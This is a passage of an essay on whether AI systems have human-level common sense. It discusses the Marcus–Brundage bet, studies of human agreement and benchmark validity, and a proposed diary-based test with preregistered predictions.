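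People often change standards without noticing. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Marcus (2026) called this amazing in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* but denied that it showed general intelligence, because Alpöge had guided the work for months. Alpöge deserves part of the credit for that guidance, since choosing what to pursue is a large part of research, but his help is weak evidence that Claude is below human level, because no mathematician had managed the proof alone either.

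### The Marcus-Brundage bet

A bet about general intelligence mixes all of these standards. On 30 December 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet Marcus that AI systems would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If Brundage is right, Marcus will give 2,000 dollars to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give 20,000 dollars to a charity Marcus chooses. At those odds, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91 per cent sure of winning.

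By Marcus and Brundage's description, ordinary adults could do four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film and learning a new video game. Two call for experts, such as writing a legal brief without inventing cases. The last four are at the limit of what anyone can do, such as making a Nobel-calibre discovery. An ordinary adult would score four and lose, and an AI that did all the ordinary and expert tasks would lose with six, so a win for Marcus would not show that AI falls short of the ordinary person. A win for Brundage would be strong evidence of generality, as both men agreed, though they left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

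According to *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts, Marcus expected no single system to solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. On 2 September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number solved was "approximately zero". That is his own count, but under the terms a panel of judges decides. He also made it before GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, whose unfamiliar games resemble the video game task. AI systems may also be able to turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check, but the agreed test requires success on all 20 papers.

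Outside forecasters initially favoured Marcus. In early 2025, the 54 forecasts on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* together gave him an 83 per cent chance. The site also gave a 99 per cent chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030. The forecasters evidently expected Marcus to win because AI would fail the hardest tasks.

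### How far do people agree about common sense?

Comparing a model with ordinary people is simple only if those people agree with each other. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) uses 4,407 statements, from "A grain of sand is very small" to "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Each of 2,046 people recruited online saw 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. Only 12 of the 21 people who rated the statement about success agreed with it.

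Nguyen and colleagues then scored every person, and 35 language models, by how well they fitted in:

`commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)`

Consensus is the share of statements on which the respondent sides with the majority, and awareness is the share on which the respondent correctly predicts the majority view. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3 per cent, higher than 64.5 per cent of the people. But 25 of the 35 models fell below the human median, and Claude 3 Opus beat only about a third of the participants. A model at that level is well within the human range, which is close to what Chen and colleagues ask for, but it is still worse than the typical person. Within a family of models, a tenfold increase in weights was associated with a score 8.6 percentage points higher.

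To check how consistent the human judgments were, the team randomly split the participants in half and scored how widely each half agreed on each statement. The two halves' scores had a correlation of 0.60, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The highest correlation between any model's scores and the human scores was 0.43, and GPT-4o's was 0.13.

The 0.60 figure overstates how much people disagree. Each half had only 11 or 12 raters per statement, so chance accounts for some of the difference. The usual correction, `2r / (1 + r)`, gives about 0.75 for two groups the size of the whole sample. Considerable disagreement would remain. People agreed more on facts than on opinions, by 9.4 points on average, and more on the physical world than on social life. Almost all the models also scored higher on those kinds of statement.

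So a test should report where a model falls in the range of human scores, separately for physical and social questions, instead of comparing it with a single human score. Few people who stop to think would defend the wrong answer to the car wash question, but the answer key for a question about tact or ambition may be only its writer's opinion. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits of existing tests in which new raters disagreed with up to a quarter of the official answers.

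### Do benchmark scores predict anything?

In a 2023 survey, *Benchmarks for Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, Ernest Davis counted 139 common sense benchmarks, of which 102 used text, 18 images, 12 video and seven simulated physical surroundings. He found that many were flawed and that many aspects of common sense had no test at all. He concluded that nobody could reliably measure how much common sense AI systems had.

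One response is to repair the flawed tests. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (August 2026), Ine Gevers and Walter Daelemans checked whether repairs help. They ran 23 downloadable models, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, on the original and repaired versions of four well-known benchmarks: WinoGrande, HellaSwag, and one test each of social and physical common sense. They also gave the models eight other tasks that depend on unstated information, such as recognizing an indirect request or keeping track of a character's mistaken belief.

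Three of the four repaired benchmarks ranked the models much as the originals had. The exception was WinoWhat, a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, which was worse at predicting how the models ranked on mistaken beliefs. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.35 with the ranking on mistaken beliefs, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande's.

The common sense scores were useful for only a few of the tasks. Gevers and Daelemans used five families of models to predict the results of a sixth. On tasks about mistaken beliefs, and on judging whether a series of physical steps makes sense, adding the scores explained nearly half the variation in accuracy. Without them, predictions from model size and general test scores were at best slightly better than guessing the average. The scores helped a little with one or two other tasks, and not at all with detecting sarcasm or working out what a speaker feels.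 Typically, about one of the three best models on a benchmark was also among the three best on a task.

The models were all fairly small, and some tasks had very few questions (one had 31). Gevers and Daelemans compared the probabilities that models assigned to fixed answers, so the results may not carry over to reasoning models that write out their steps. The results do show that a good score on a common sense test is not yet evidence of common sense elsewhere. François Chollet, who created the first ARC test, made a similar argument in 2019. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), he held that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data.

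### A test that both sides could accept

A better test would draw its questions from everyday life. Several hundred people could keep a diary for a month and note each time something unexpected turned out to matter, such as a flight, a strike or a shop that no longer took cash. If the month fell after the models' training had ended, the answers couldn't be in the training data. Researchers would then choose entries at random before showing any of them to a model. SaliTrap instead kept the items that had made models fail, and Marcus and Davis filtered their GPT-3 prompts in much the same way. Each entry would also need a second version in which the unexpected thing doesn't matter, so that a model couldn't score well just by raising objections.

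The model would be given only the goal, for instance that someone wants to cook steak for her son tonight. It could ask the diarist a limited number of questions, which she would answer truthfully without volunteering anything. Most tests state the important fact in the question, but here the model would have to think of it. The limit would stop the model from asking about sea monsters like McCarthy's dunce.

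People would have to take the test too, with the same wording, the same number of questions and payment for good answers. Human scores on questions with hidden conditions, such as the car wash question, varied widely depending on how researchers collected them, so a baseline collected in an easier or harder setting would not allow a fair comparison. The test would also need to be large. If the true success rate is 90 per cent, 100 questions measure it to within about six percentage points either way, and 1,000 to within about two.

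After each failure, researchers would check in a separate conversation whether the model had the knowledge it needed, such as the fact that planes can be late. If it didn't, that would support the critics who say that text leaves too much out. If the model knew the fact but didn't use it, reporting bias can't explain the failure, and the fault lies in how the model decides what is relevant.

Comparing text-only models with others is harder, because the leading companies routinely train on images. A fair comparison needs two models trained on the same text with the same methods, one of them also trained on images and video. A company could afford this at full scale, but a university could do it only with small models, which might not show the same effect. Evaluators should also test both models with and without tools.

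Finally, each side should write down its predictions before anyone sees the results. This has worked in narrower disputes. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt made a bet in 2025 about whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, and had conceded it by August 2026. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) uses a more informative method. It names two tasks in each of five fields, including video games, logistics and mathematics, and gives AI about an 80 per cent chance of doing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20 per cent chance of doing the harder one. If these forecasts are sound, AI should do about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones, so a reader can check the forecaster's judgment as well as the machines' abilities. The judges should be independent, because people can misjudge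 their own bets, as Scott Alexander did when he declared victory too early in his bet on image generators.

### What each side should expect

The critics make claims of different strengths, and the diary test would bear on each in a different way:

| Claim | Result on new diary entries | Effect of adding images | Trend as models improve | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only models will fall short | Text-only models do clearly worse than the median person | Possibly large | Text-only models level off below people | A text-only model that matches the median person |
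| Systems built on language models will fall short | They do clearly worse, even with tools | Small | New failures stay as easy to find as before | Such a system matching the median person on two tests in a row, with new entries each time |
| Any system that learns only from data will fail | Every such system does clearly worse | Small or none | The gap stays until people build in explicit reasoning | A trained system that matches the median person without hand-written rules or tools |
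| Scaling with further training will succeed | The best models match people, or will by a stated date | Useful but not essential | Failures become rarer with each generation | Failures that stop becoming rarer while the loss keeps falling |

A text-only model that matched the median person without tools would refute all the critics. The same result from a model trained on images would not refute the claim about text-only models. If a system succeeded only with tools, Marcus and Davis could reply that the tools had supplied the explicit reasoning the two had asked for, which is why the run without tools matters.

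Sutton's objection, that a model with fixed weights can't learn from its situation, needs a longer test. A model and a newly hired assistant could each help the same households for several months. If Sutton is right, the assistant will make fewer mistakes over time, while the model will improve only as much as its notes allow.

The scaling view is hard to refute without a deadline, since its supporters can always ask for a larger model. Critics can also say that a successful system is not really a language model. To settle the question, supporters would have to commit in advance to a year by which scaling should succeed, and critics would have to list the systems they count as language models.

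Even a perfect score would leave some doubt. A model that handled 300 entries without a serious mistake would probably have a failure rate below one per cent, but only for situations like those in the diaries. Nobody can draw a random sample of all the situations people may face, because nobody has a list of them. The examiner therefore faces McCarthy's problem too, which limits any claim about how often a model would fail in the world at large. Comparing the model with people is safer, because both would work from the same diaries.
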